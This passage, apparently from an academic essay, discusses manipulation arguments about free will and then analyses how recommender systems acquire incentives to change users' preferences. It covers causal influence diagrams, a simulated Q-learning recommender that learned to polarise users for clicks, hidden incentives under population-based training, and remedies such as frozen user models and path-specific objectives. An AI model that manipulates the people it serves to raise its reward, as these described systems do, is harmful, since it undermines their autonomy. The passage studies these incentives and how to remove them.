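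One could object that the boss's order is part of the assassin's reasons, so her decision is just as stable as his. But then she would be the only source, and the boss would escape blame. The pothole case does not depend on this point, and it seems decisive against the idea that responsibility belongs to whichever cause has the strongest relation to the outcome. It is a weaker objection to comparing causes in this way, because Diana's intention still has a more stable relation to Manny's theft than anything in Danny's distant past has to Danny's. Tierney and Glick agree that such comparisons are useful for finding the best place to intervene. For example, filling in the pothole may be the best way to prevent another crash, regardless of who was to blame for this one.

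Torek, in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, looks for a difference between manipulation and determinism that does not require ranking causes. Diana's control over Manny does not depend on how he deliberates, because if he had reasoned differently she would have worked through some other motive. Torek argues that ordinary determinism, which governs Danny, contains nothing like this. Tiny physical differences can grow into large ones, so only a complete microscopic description of the past fixes what Danny does. At that level the best-known laws of physics work in both directions, so a different decision by Danny would imply a different past, just as a different past would imply a different decision. Torek doesn't claim that Danny causes his past, only that it is not fixed independently of him, whereas Diana's plan is fixed independently of Manny. This avoids the trouble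 with the boss and the assassin, but it means giving up the very natural view that the past is fixed independently of what we do.

### Whether Diana could know enough

In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias (2023) challenge the manipulation case itself. They argue that, contrary to what many philosophers assume, no being could be well-informed enough to predict everything in a deterministic universe with laws like ours, because information cannot travel faster than light.

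They imagine a chain of 5,000 dominoes that takes 500 seconds to fall, and the last domino switches on a sign. As the first one falls, the sun emits a flare, whose radiation arrives about 500 seconds later and disables the switch. Nobody on Earth could have known about the flare when the first domino fell, even with complete knowledge of the laws of nature and of everything that could have affected them by then. Diana has the same problem on a larger scale. If a civilisation thirty light years away sends a message on the day she makes the zygote, it reaches Earth thirty years later, and Manny may stay at home to watch the news. She could not have allowed for this, so she cannot guarantee the theft.

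Someone could reply that Diana might get lucky, or that she stands outside the universe and sees all of it. Deery and Nahmias answer that a lucky Diana has no more control than any other cause in Manny's past, and that placing her outside the universe adds a theological assumption to determinism. They conclude that, at best, the argument shows that free will is impossible in deterministic universes unlike ours.

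The 2023 article does not answer Tierney and Glick, since it explicitly sets the earlier reply aside and offers no way to weigh reliability against stability. If its argument succeeds, compatibilists have less need of the earlier reply, because they can reject the original-design case as evidence about human freedom without deciding who the source of the theft is. But the argument also weakens the contrast that reply relied on. Every entry in Diana's column of the table is "theft" only because she foresees everything, and a Diana who had to wait for light to reach her would sometimes fail.

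De Marco and Cyr add that manipulators do not need perfect prediction, because people form long-term intentions, carry them out and control one another without it. That seems right, and the dean certainly did not need perfect prediction to change Beth.

### What the account says about a preference's history

Like a historical theory, Deery and Nahmias's test depends on facts beyond the agent's present psychology. But it checks for someone else's control over an act, so it often misses a damaging history in which nobody had that control.

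De Marco and Cyr discuss Mele's case of Sally, a very gentle woman. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of a killer, and the next day she murders a neighbour. Natalie also commits murder after a freak electromagnetic storm changes her in much the same way. The test can plausibly trace Sally's act to the psychologists. But the storm would not have led Natalie to murder under most other conditions, so the test identifies her own decision as the source. Deery and Nahmias accept this sort of result, and cite experiments in which people excuse a manipulated agent more readily if the manipulator intended the outcome. De Marco and Cyr think the evidence is weak. One set of studies found only a small difference in blame. Another compared a man drugged into a desperate urge to kill with a man who lashed out after a nut fell into his coffee, and these men differ in much more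 than whether anyone intended the result.

In another pair of cases, Mac owns a machine that rewrites people's values by radio signal. He drives over a rumble strip, his coffee cup falls on the machine's button, and the signal hits Claudia on a passing bus. She goes home and kills her neighbour. In one version Mac was on his way to manipulate someone else, while in the other he was on his way to make this same change to Claudia and would have done so later if the cup had not fallen. De Marco and Cyr argue that the test probably locates the source in Claudia in the first version and in Mac in the second. But the same accident produced her new values in both versions, so a theory about how preferences form should presumably treat them alike.

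Deery and Nahmias mean their account of sourcehood to be general, so we could apply it to a preference instead of an act, such as Beth's devotion to philosophy. If the brainwashers are effective, the source of her devotion is the dean's decision, which reasonably describes what went wrong. But suppose a teacher had set out to win Beth over with good arguments, trying a new one whenever the last one failed. The teacher's intention would also have a stable relation to Beth's devotion, though it would work through her judgment instead of bypassing it. Because the test ranks causes only by how dependably they lead to the outcome, a sufficiently persuasive teacher would count as more of a source than an unreliable team of brainwashers.

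## Influence diagrams in which the user's preferences can change

Deery and Nahmias's test identifies the source of something that has already happened. To judge before deployment whether a recommender is likely to steer its users, engineers can use a causal influence diagram to check whether changing a user's preferences could help the system score well. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that this kind of analysis doesn't require fully understanding how the system works internally.

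### Decisions, information and utility

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with decision nodes, utility nodes and ordinary variables. The system sets the decision, such as which posts to show, and maximises the utility, such as clicks. Arrows have their usual causal meaning, except that an arrow into a decision also means that the system can observe that variable before it decides. Everitt and colleagues draw a recommender roughly like this:

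- Original opinion → Model of the user's opinion → Posts
- Original opinion → Influenced opinion
- Posts → Influenced opinion → Clicks
- Posts → Clicks

Here Posts is the decision and Clicks is the utility. The diagram shows only which variables affect which, so we need equations to calculate anything. A structural causal influence model consists of the diagram, a background factor for each variable, a probability distribution that makes those factors independent, and an equation for every variable except the decision. A policy is an equation for the decision. Adding one gives us an ordinary structural causal model like the one for Ruth's month, and interventions and counterfactuals work as before. An optimal policy is one that maximizes expected utility.

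Everitt and colleagues' results cover diagrams with one decision. They can still apply to a Markov decision process, because we can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision.

### When changing an opinion pays

Suppose the recommender chooses between apolitical and political posts for Ruth's feed this week. If it shows apolitical posts, she stays moderate and clicks on each one with probability 0.5. If it shows political posts, she becomes polarised and clicks on each one with probability 0.8. If she saw the same political posts but stayed moderate, she would click on each one with probability 0.4. The optimal policy is to show political posts, because 0.8 is more than 0.5.

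A nested counterfactual, like the one for Ruth's month, shows how much of this comes through her opinion. If she saw the political posts but held the opinion that apolitical posts would have left her with, her click probability would be only 0.4. In general, let U be the utility, X any variable and d an alternative decision. U with the subscript X_d is the utility the system would get if it followed its policy but X took the value it would have had under d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

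E[U_{X_d} | what the system observes] ≠ E[U | what the system observes].

Everitt and colleagues do not state explicitly how to choose d. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, makes clear that one choice of d is enough, in one situation that can actually arise. In Ruth's case 0.4 differs from 0.8, so there is an incentive on her opinion. The change in her opinion also determines what she sees, because without it apolitical posts would have the higher value, 0.5 against 0.4.

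The definition requires only that the two quantities differ. If a moderate user clicked on political posts with probability 0.9, political posts would still be optimal and there would still be an incentive on Ruth's opinion, but polarising her would reduce the system's clicks. An incentive in this sense means that influencing the variable affects the score. We have to look at the numbers to see which direction of influence raises it.

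We can often rule out an incentive from the diagram alone, without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so replacing X with X_d does not change the utility. If there is a path, some equations produce an incentive, such as those that make each variable on the path copy the one before it, but others may not.

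In the recommender diagram, the path Posts → Influenced opinion → Clicks meets the criterion. Ruth's original opinion does not, because nothing the system shows her now can change what she thought last week. The criterion improves on an older definition, which counted any variable the system would benefit from controlling. Carey and colleagues note that under the older definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so.

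Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. The graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and it is only as accurate as the causal assumptions behind it. The method also works poorly when causal relationships themselves change over time.

### Predicting clicks from the original opinion

Everitt and colleagues propose removing the incentive by rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original opinion.

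| Posts | Ruth's opinion afterwards | Real click probability | Prediction from her original opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | Moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Political | Polarised | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Apolitical posts are now the best choice. Political posts would still polarise Ruth, but her new opinion no longer affects the utility, so no path to the utility passes through it. If we substitute the opinion that political posts would have given her, the predicted probability stays at 0.5. The incentive on predicted clicks remains, so the system still looks for posts that suit her existing tastes.

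Ruth's opinion can still change after the incentive is removed. Suppose a moderate user would click on political posts with probability 0.6. The frozen model then predicts 0.6 for political posts and 0.5 for apolitical ones, so the system shows political posts and Ruth becomes polarised anyway. Compared with an apolitical feed, the system has induced a preference shift without having an incentive to do so, because Everitt and colleagues' definition of an incentive deliberately excludes such side effects.

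Carey and colleagues add that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, a system might earn reward for the replies Ruth writes, which depend on how irritable she is. If the posts that irritate her also polarise her, the incentive on her mood will produce much the same feed as an incentive on her opinion would.

### User tampering

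The diagram so far has one decision, but a recommender trained by reinforcement learning chooses posts repeatedly. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) draw a diagram with repeated decisions in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. In a typical design, the state records how the user responded to recent recommendations. A naive diagram would have arrows from the current state and recommendation to the next state, and from the states to the reward.

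Kasirzadeh and Evans use two students to show what this leaves out. Alice and Bob have just joined a platform, and each has clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has the same record for both, so it treats them as being in the same state. But Alice is more likely than Bob to click if the next article is about federal politics, so something outside the record must affect what they do next.

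Kasirzadeh and Evans represent it with a hidden variable, θ, for the user's interests at each step. It has an arrow to the next state, because interests affect clicks. It also has an arrow from the previous recommendation, because what people read can change their interests. This creates paths of the form

Recommendation → θ → Later state → Later reward

and hence a possible instrumental control incentive on θ. Designers are happy for the system to increase its reward along paths that run only through the recorded states, since that is how it learns to show people things they like. The worry is about the paths through θ.

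The two authors then distinguish between whether a system could learn to tamper with users and whether it does so. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can influence θ and some such influence would increase its expected reward. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one state, its policy recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Because the second definition compares policies, it can be used to detect that a system takes advantage of its influence, but not to measure how far anyone's preferences moved.

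Kasirzadeh and Evans's hidden variable is also very broad. They use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so the same diagram could represent a system that told Alice about an upcoming election and one that gave her a taste for political quarrels.

### Why fixes for reward tampering do not carry over

Researchers had already studied a similar problem called reward tampering, in which a system gains by altering the function that calculates its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommender's user is part of the environment, not the reward function, even though her response decides whether a recommendation succeeded. The reward function is a fixed rule that turns recorded clicks into numbers. The user's interests affect which state comes next.

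The difference matters for the remedies. In the standard model of reward tampering, the reward function has a correct setting that the system's actions cannot change, and the system can tamper only with its estimate of that setting. Recommendations, however, change the user's interests themselves. Three of the proposed remedies also assume that the hidden quantity has no effect on the next state, but a recommender's state records clicks, which depend on the user's interests. If engineers removed all such information from the state, the system could not learn which recommendations work, and there would be little point in using reinforcement learning.

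A fourth remedy, which does not need that assumption, amounts to the frozen user model. Kasirzadeh and Evans think it could work in theory, but they worry that people's interests also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. If Ruth took up politics after a conversation with a neighbour, a system using last year's model would still show her very little political content. Updating the model from her recent clicks would solve this, but it would also bring the system's own influence back into the model. Engineers would need some way to distinguish changes caused by the system from other changes, which Kasirzadeh and Evans regard as an open problem.

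### A simulated recommender that polarises

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to test whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Its state consists of six counts: the number of posts it has shown from each source and the number of those the user clicked. The discount factor is 0.999, so late clicks are worth nearly as much as early ones.

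There are five users. The "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others, the "strong right" user has the same rates with left and right swapped, and two moderates and a centrist lie between them. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. This greatly simplifies an effect that researchers have reported among real social media users, who can become more partisan after seeing a lot of content from the other side.

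Tampering with the user's preferences might produce more clicks. Showing the strong left user only left-wing posts would produce an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If the first eight posts are right-wing, they produce an average of only 0.8 clicks, but the total exceeds 12 if this plan raises her click rate on the remaining 22 posts above about 0.51. At the maximum rate of 0.75, the total would average 17.3.

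Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. They chose the basic version over the neural-network version that industry prefers because it provably converges to the best policy. They then ran the trained policy 10,000 times with each user. The recommender showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing posts in the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it switched mainly to right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The pattern also appeared with four users who were not part of the training.

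The centrist is a useful check because the polarising effect doesn't apply to her, and the system showed her what she already liked. This is roughly the comparison that the definition of exploitation requires, and it makes the detour with the other users hard to explain except as a response to the effect.

The simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm can discover and use a polarising effect when one exists, even though no part of the algorithm explicitly represents the user's preferences. Because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the effect into the simulation, it doesn't show how often platforms face one that is so large and regular.

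Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the trained policy with a cruder one that recommends at random for the first ten posts and then sticks to whichever source has done best. The cruder policy earned a similar number of clicks. They find this worrying, because repeated training led to the tampering policy even though a reasonable alternative was available. The cruder policy still polarises users by accident, because about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side, and it probably owes some of its clicks to that. With that caveat, one could also take the result as mildly good news, since it suggests that a platform could avoid deliberate tampering without losing many clicks.

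### When the user model has learned from the influence

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises a more basic objection to the frozen user model. Whether the model works depends on where its predictions come from, and the influence diagram doesn't show this.

Suppose engineers train the model on last year's logs, in which users who began a week as moderates saw political posts all week, became polarised, and clicked on 80% of those posts. The model learns that users who start out moderate click on political posts with probability 0.8. It predicts the same for Ruth from her original opinion, as the proposal requires, so the recommender fills her feed with politics. The diagram still has no path from posts through her influenced opinion to the utility, but the polarising effect has entered the utility through the training data.

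Kenton and colleagues show such dependencies by adding a second node for each variable, representing the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its direct causes. They call the result a mechanised causal graph. In their introductory example, a mouse chooses between going left and going right, and the cheese is usually on the right. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse had time to learn this, it would choose differently. The graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism that places the cheese to the mechanism behind the mouse's choice.

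"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition, a trained recommender whose policy no longer changes is usually not an agent by itself, but the recommender together with its training process is.

We can apply this test to Ruth's recommender by imagining that political posts stop polarising people. In new logs, moderates would then click on 40% of political posts, the model would predict 0.4, and a recommender trained on that model would switch to apolitical posts. The posts it shows her therefore depend on how posts change opinions. In the mechanised graph, this dependence is a path from the mechanism behind influenced opinions, through the mechanism behind predicted clicks, to the policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system can influence its users in a goal-directed way,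 even though the original diagram seems to rule this out.

Everitt and colleagues partly anticipated the problem. They say the model must predict what the original user would click on, excluding the effects of earlier posts, and suggest training it to predict clicks on each post as if the user saw it alone. Carey and colleagues suggest showing each user only one post in the training data. A model trained this way would predict a click probability of about 0.4 for political posts whether or not a week of them polarises people, provided that a single post has little effect. The proposal can therefore work, but the same diagram describes both a system that works and one that doesn't, so nobody can tell from the diagram alone which kind they have.

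According to Kenton and colleagues, we can trust this kind of graphical analysis only if no mechanism other than the system's policy depends on another mechanism. They consider this assumption reasonable in many settings. It looks much less safe for recommenders, because platforms commonly train their user models on past behaviour, which earlier recommendations helped to shape.

Drawing too few agents can cause a similar error. In an actor-critic system, the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those estimates to choose actions. If a modeller draws only the critic as an agent, with the goal of making accurate estimates, the diagram shows no incentive to influence the environment, even though the two components together do influence it to gain reward.

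*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses influence diagrams to check a different way of cutting the path. The method trains a system to maximise only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The paper proves that such a system has no instrumental control incentive on later states or later rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates incentives on all of them. In a recommender, an editor might rate each slate for its long-term value to the user. The system would gain nothing from changing the user's tastes to earn more clicks next month, but it would still have an incentive to win over the editor.

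The overseer must also judge without seeing how the action turned out. In experiments that did not involve recommenders, Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step exploitation of the reward could return when approval depended on outcomes. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' objection, since in both cases information about the system's effects enters a quantity that was supposed to be independent of them. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems, because it may prevent those systems from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

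### Incentives and intentions

A decision problem may create an incentive that a particular system does not act on. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means for a system to intend an outcome. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would become just as good for it when guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get it anyway. But he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

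Agents can also act for several reasons that would not be enough on their own. The full definition therefore allows an agent to intend a set of outcomes together, as long as no smaller set would make the alternative just as good. This condition excludes side effects like the loss of the car.

Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, so an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a path from the decision to the utility. Intention and the incentive can still differ. Suppose that polarisation makes Ruth click more on everything, so that she would click on apolitical posts with probability 0.8 as well. If she were certain to become polarised anyway, apolitical posts would do just as well as political ones. A recommender that chooses political posts therefore intends to polarise her.

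Suppose instead that her opinion makes no difference to her clicks on apolitical posts, so they would earn only 0.5 even if her polarisation were guaranteed. With only these two options, the definition implies that the recommender does not intend to polarise her, although the incentive is the same as before (0.8 against 0.4). But the result changes if we add a third option, political posts in a calmer tone that would leave her moderate. These normally earn 0.4, but they would earn 0.8 if she were certain to become polarised anyway, so the recommender now counts as intending to polarise her. The answer therefore depends on an option the system doesn't take, which is a little awkward, and anyone who applies the definition to a platform would have to justify the list of alternatives.

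This first definition also makes intention depend on the agent's beliefs, which are hard to establish for a machine. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which we fix an outcome in advance and see whether the system acts differently. They tried this with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. They take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

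Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated some instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. A more natural explanation is that the extra sentence alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating. The same difficulty could arise with a recommender. We could retrain one on simulated users who become polarised whatever they see, and check whether it still shows them political posts. But such users might differ from the original ones in other ways that affect the recommender's policy, and nobody could ethically run the experiment on real people.

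### Reflection and the path to a preference

A historical theory of autonomy is concerned with how Ruth's opinion changed, and an incentive reveals little about that. A recommender that polarises her with careful reporting has the same diagram as one that uses outrage and, if the click probabilities are the same, the same incentive on her opinion. Mele would want to know whether the process bypassed her capacities for judgment. Christman would want to know whether she would have resisted the process, or would reject the result on learning how it came about. The diagram has no variable for either question.

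We could bring back the reflection variable from the graph of Ruth's month, so that the path becomes

Posts → Reflection → Influenced opinion → Clicks.

However, the system may now also have an incentive to influence the user's reflection, according to the graphical criterion. This could lead it to give her better arguments, or to find the arguments she is worst at examining. These two cases look the same in the diagram unless the modeller also represents how well she is reasoning.

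The absence of an incentive also does not show that a preference has an acceptable history. No one had an incentive to change the tastes of Elster's fox. The frozen recommender that polarised Ruth as a side effect had no incentive to do so, but it could have bypassed her judgment just as thoroughly as a recommender that had one.

An incentive is still a good reason to look more closely. A system that gains from changing a preference will tend to use whatever route works best, which need not involve the person's judgment. Engineers can remove the incentive with a frozen user model, or with a path-specific objective, which counts only effects along chosen causal paths. But if they block every path through Ruth's opinion, the system also no longer gains by persuading her with good reasons.

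## Objectives that ignore effects passing through preferences

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning more about its users or by changing them so that they become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive. A recommender may cause such a shift by driving some people off the platform or by inducing preference shifts in those who stay. Auto-induced shifts are not always bad. For example, a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions makes crashes rarer, as intended.

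### Myopic systems that behave as if they plan

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise a system's score, and hidden if the system would not learn that behaviour no matter how long it trained. For example, the incentive to make Ruth more political is usually hidden from a myopic recommender, because nothing in its training connects this month's posts with next month's clicks.

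"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" shows that a routine change to training can reveal a hidden incentive. In population-based training, engineers train many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replace the worst-scoring fifth with duplicates of the best-scoring fifth. Each copy may optimize only its immediate score, but one that happens to have made its users more predictable will score well later, so the procedure duplicates it.

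One of their tests shows that a myopic objective does not guarantee myopic behaviour. An agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point on the next move, so a myopic agent should never cooperate. Agents almost never cooperated under ordinary training, but they often did under population-based training with large populations. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 also settled into mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a starting point chosen to encourage this. The agent usually repeats its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating comes just after it has cooperated, when rewards are high. The algorithm then credits those rewards to the current move instead of the previous one.

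Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the system sees which type of user has arrived and puts an article at the top of her page. The more she likes that type of article, the more often users of her type visit in future. Her interest in that type of article also rises slightly whether or not she likes it, because repeated exposure can make a story seem more credible.

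With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, and users' interests drifted faster and further. When accuracy was above about 60%, recommenders with population-based training had caused more drift than equally accurate ones without it, so higher accuracy does not fully explain the difference. Because Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, the experiment shows only that the training method can increase drift, not how much drift real platforms cause.

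Krueger and colleagues' proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the copies among separate groups of users at every step. If a copy makes its users more predictable, the next copy to arrive gets the benefit. In the game, this reduced cooperation almost to ordinary levels, although it remained as high as 20% in one setting with a small population. In the news simulation, context swapping made no significant difference to the drift when combined with population-based training. They think it was unsuitable there because the groups start out identical but diverge, so what works for one group may not work for another.

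They add that removing an incentive to change preferences is different from creating an incentive to preserve them. A system rewarded for keeping Ruth's preferences as they are would gain by hiding good arguments from her.

### Delicate states and stability

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more general remedy. It is difficult to write down which preferences users ought to have, so they instead divide the environment into parts that designers can safely reward and parts that the system should have no incentive to control.

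They call a part of the environment delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for. There may be no defensible ranking of its possible values, as with political views, or designers may be unable to describe the ranking reliably. A reward could also be illegal, as when a trading system would profit from moving a market price, or unenforceable, as when the system could alter the mechanism that delivers the reward. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, just as we ask judges to apply the law without regard to political consequences. A part of the environment is manipulable if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.

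Removing a system's incentive to influence a delicate state makes the system safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is stable but manipulable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling. Similarly, making people type a command before they delete a folder prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker.

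They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think independently and face many competing influences. But a personalised feed may push Ruth in the same direction every day, so this reason for expecting stability is weaker for recommenders.

### How the objective works

A path-specific objective gives the system credit for the effects of an action along some causal paths and not others. To exclude the paths through a user's preferences, we:

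1. choose a default action, ā, and assume a policy for all later steps;
2. work out how the user's preferences, Z, would develop after the default action, and call the result Z_ā; and
3. score each possible action, a, by the utility it would bring if preferences developed as Z_ā while everything else responded to a.

The system then chooses the action with the highest expected value of

U_{a, Z_ā}.

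This is a nested counterfactual like the one that defines an instrumental control incentive, but here the system maximises it. Strictly speaking, the path-specific effect is this quantity minus the utility of the default action. That utility is the same whichever action is being evaluated, so leaving it out does not change which action is best.

Suppose Ruth's interest in politics is 2 out of 10 and would rise to 4 by next week if her feed were random, because an election is coming. For simplicity, assume that all of next week's posts will be political and that she will click on 10% of them for each point of interest, so 40% if her interest is 4 and 70% if it is 7. The recommender is choosing this week's slate.

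| This week's slate | Posts she sees next week | Her interest next week | Actual clicks next week | Clicks with interest held at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (the default) | 10 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Mostly political | 12 | 7 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| Local news | 13 | 4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

A system that maximises actual clicks chooses the political slate, while one with the path-specific objective chooses local news. The path-specific objective still counts the 0.8 extra clicks that the political slate gains from more frequent visits, but not the 3.6 it gains from Ruth's heightened interest. It also accounts for the election's effect, which a user model with interest fixed at 2 would leave out.

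In the influence diagram, the objective corresponds to deleting every arrow into preferences from the system's actions and from the parts of the environment those actions affect. No path then runs from the decision through preferences to the utility, so there is no instrumental control incentive on preferences, by the criterion Everitt and colleagues proved. The arrows are deleted only from the diagram used for scoring, so the slate still affects Ruth's actual preferences.

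### Why experiments cannot supply the score

If only one step matters, experiments are enough in principle to estimate the score. Over several steps, they usually are not.

Suppose the recommender shows Ruth the political slate. We score next week's clicks using the 12 posts she will see that week. But those posts also affect her interest in the third week, and the objective requires the interest she would have had after the default slate, when she would have seen only 10. The same calculation therefore has to set the number of posts to 12 along one path and 10 along another. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a recanting witness. They prove that a path-specific effect cannot be identified from any set of experiments if the graph contains a recanting witness, and that it can be identified if there is none and the background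 factors are independent.

Their example is AZT, a drug for AIDS that can cause pneumonia in their model. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and by leading doctors to prescribe antibiotics, which also affect survival. To find out how AZT would affect survival if doctors prescribed antibiotics as though the patient had not taken AZT, we would need to know whether the same patient would develop pneumonia with AZT and whether they would develop it without AZT. We cannot observe both in any trial.

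The proof constructs two models that predict the same results for every experiment but different results for the counterfactual. For a recommender, both models could describe three equally common kinds of user, who either return to the site next week or leave.

| Kind of user | Model 1, default slate | Model 1, political slate | Model 2, default slate | Model 2, political slate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
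| A | Leaves | Returns | Returns | Returns |
| B | Returns | Leaves | Returns | Leaves |
| C | Returns | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |

In both models, two thirds of users return after the default slate and one third return after the political slate, so a randomised trial cannot distinguish the models. But users who return after the political slate would have left after the default slate in Model 1 and returned in Model 2. The objective scores their later clicks using the interests they would have had after the default slate, which may depend on whether they would have returned. The political slate's score can therefore differ between the two models.

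Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. The effects are identifiable with further assumptions, which are reasonable in a simulator, where engineers can run the same user twice. For real people, the score depends on assumptions that no trial can check. An inaccurate estimate of Z_ā may lead to poor recommendations, but it still removes the system's incentive to change anyone's preferences, as long as the estimate does not depend on the action the system is choosing.

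### Estimating the default

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how preferences would have developed:

- **Policy baseline.** Choose a policy that seems trustworthy, such as random recommendations, and simulate how preferences would develop under it. They consider this the most principled option, but it requires a good simulator.
- **State baseline.** Use a rule for how preferences tend to develop on their own. This requires knowledge of the usual trend, but no simulation of an alternative recommender.
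- **Fixed state.** Assume that preferences stay as they are. This is the simplest option, and it works best when little change is likely.

Several earlier proposals are versions of these. The frozen user model is a fixed state. Context swapping is a rough policy baseline because it scores each copy on users whom other copies have influenced. But every copy eventually returns to the users it influenced, so swapping only weakens the incentive.

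Taylor (2016), *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, describes an early version of the idea and credits it to Chris Olah. In this version, the default is the agent's own policy. The agent looks for a policy that is best when the channel is held fixed at the behavior that policy would produce, which can require choosing between actions at random. One intended use was a shutdown button that an agent would have no reason to press or destroy. *Human Control* (2023) explains that the agent is meant to prepare for a shutdown instruction while ignoring its own influence on whether the instruction comes. Farquhar and colleagues extend the idea to many steps and let designers choose the default separately.

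### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, it arrives too late for most of the reward. The short path is quick, but a person is standing on it beside a river. The delicate state is the person's position, which the agent can change by pushing them into the water.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
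|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, and the game ends | Reward 1, and the game ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the game ends |
| Barge | The person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective and a fixed state scores every plan as if the person stayed on the path. Under that scoring, barging and then taking the short path is worth nothing, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1. The reward function leaves out the harm to the person, so the lower reward is not a failure. If we add a penalty of 11 for barging, the ordinary agent's total falls to −1, while the path-specific agent still earns 1.

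The agent still responds to changes it did not aim for. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent with a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes barged by accident and then took advantage of the result. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty.

A recommender built this way would not polarise Ruth to earn more clicks, but if she became polarised anyway, it would cater to her new tastes. This partly answers Kasirzadeh and Evans's worry about outdated user models, because the recommender starts each decision from the current state. But any shift it causes by accident also becomes the starting point for its next decision, and the objective gives it no reason to undo the shift.

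### Less drift in the news simulation

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, again with 10 user types and 10 article types. They used 20 environments, ran each experiment for 2,000 steps and repeated it with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the platform, reasoning that a recommender shouldn't try to influence people's tastes but can win their loyalty with good service.

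They changed the score that population-based training uses to choose which recommenders to duplicate, so that it assumed a default course for users' interests. The fixed state kept interests at their initial values. The policy baseline used random recommendations, and the state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly at every step.

All three versions reduced the drift in interests by the end of training, and the policy baseline reduced it slightly more than the others. Accuracy was similar to that of the ordinary system, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping reduced drift at first, because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and they ended up causing more drift.

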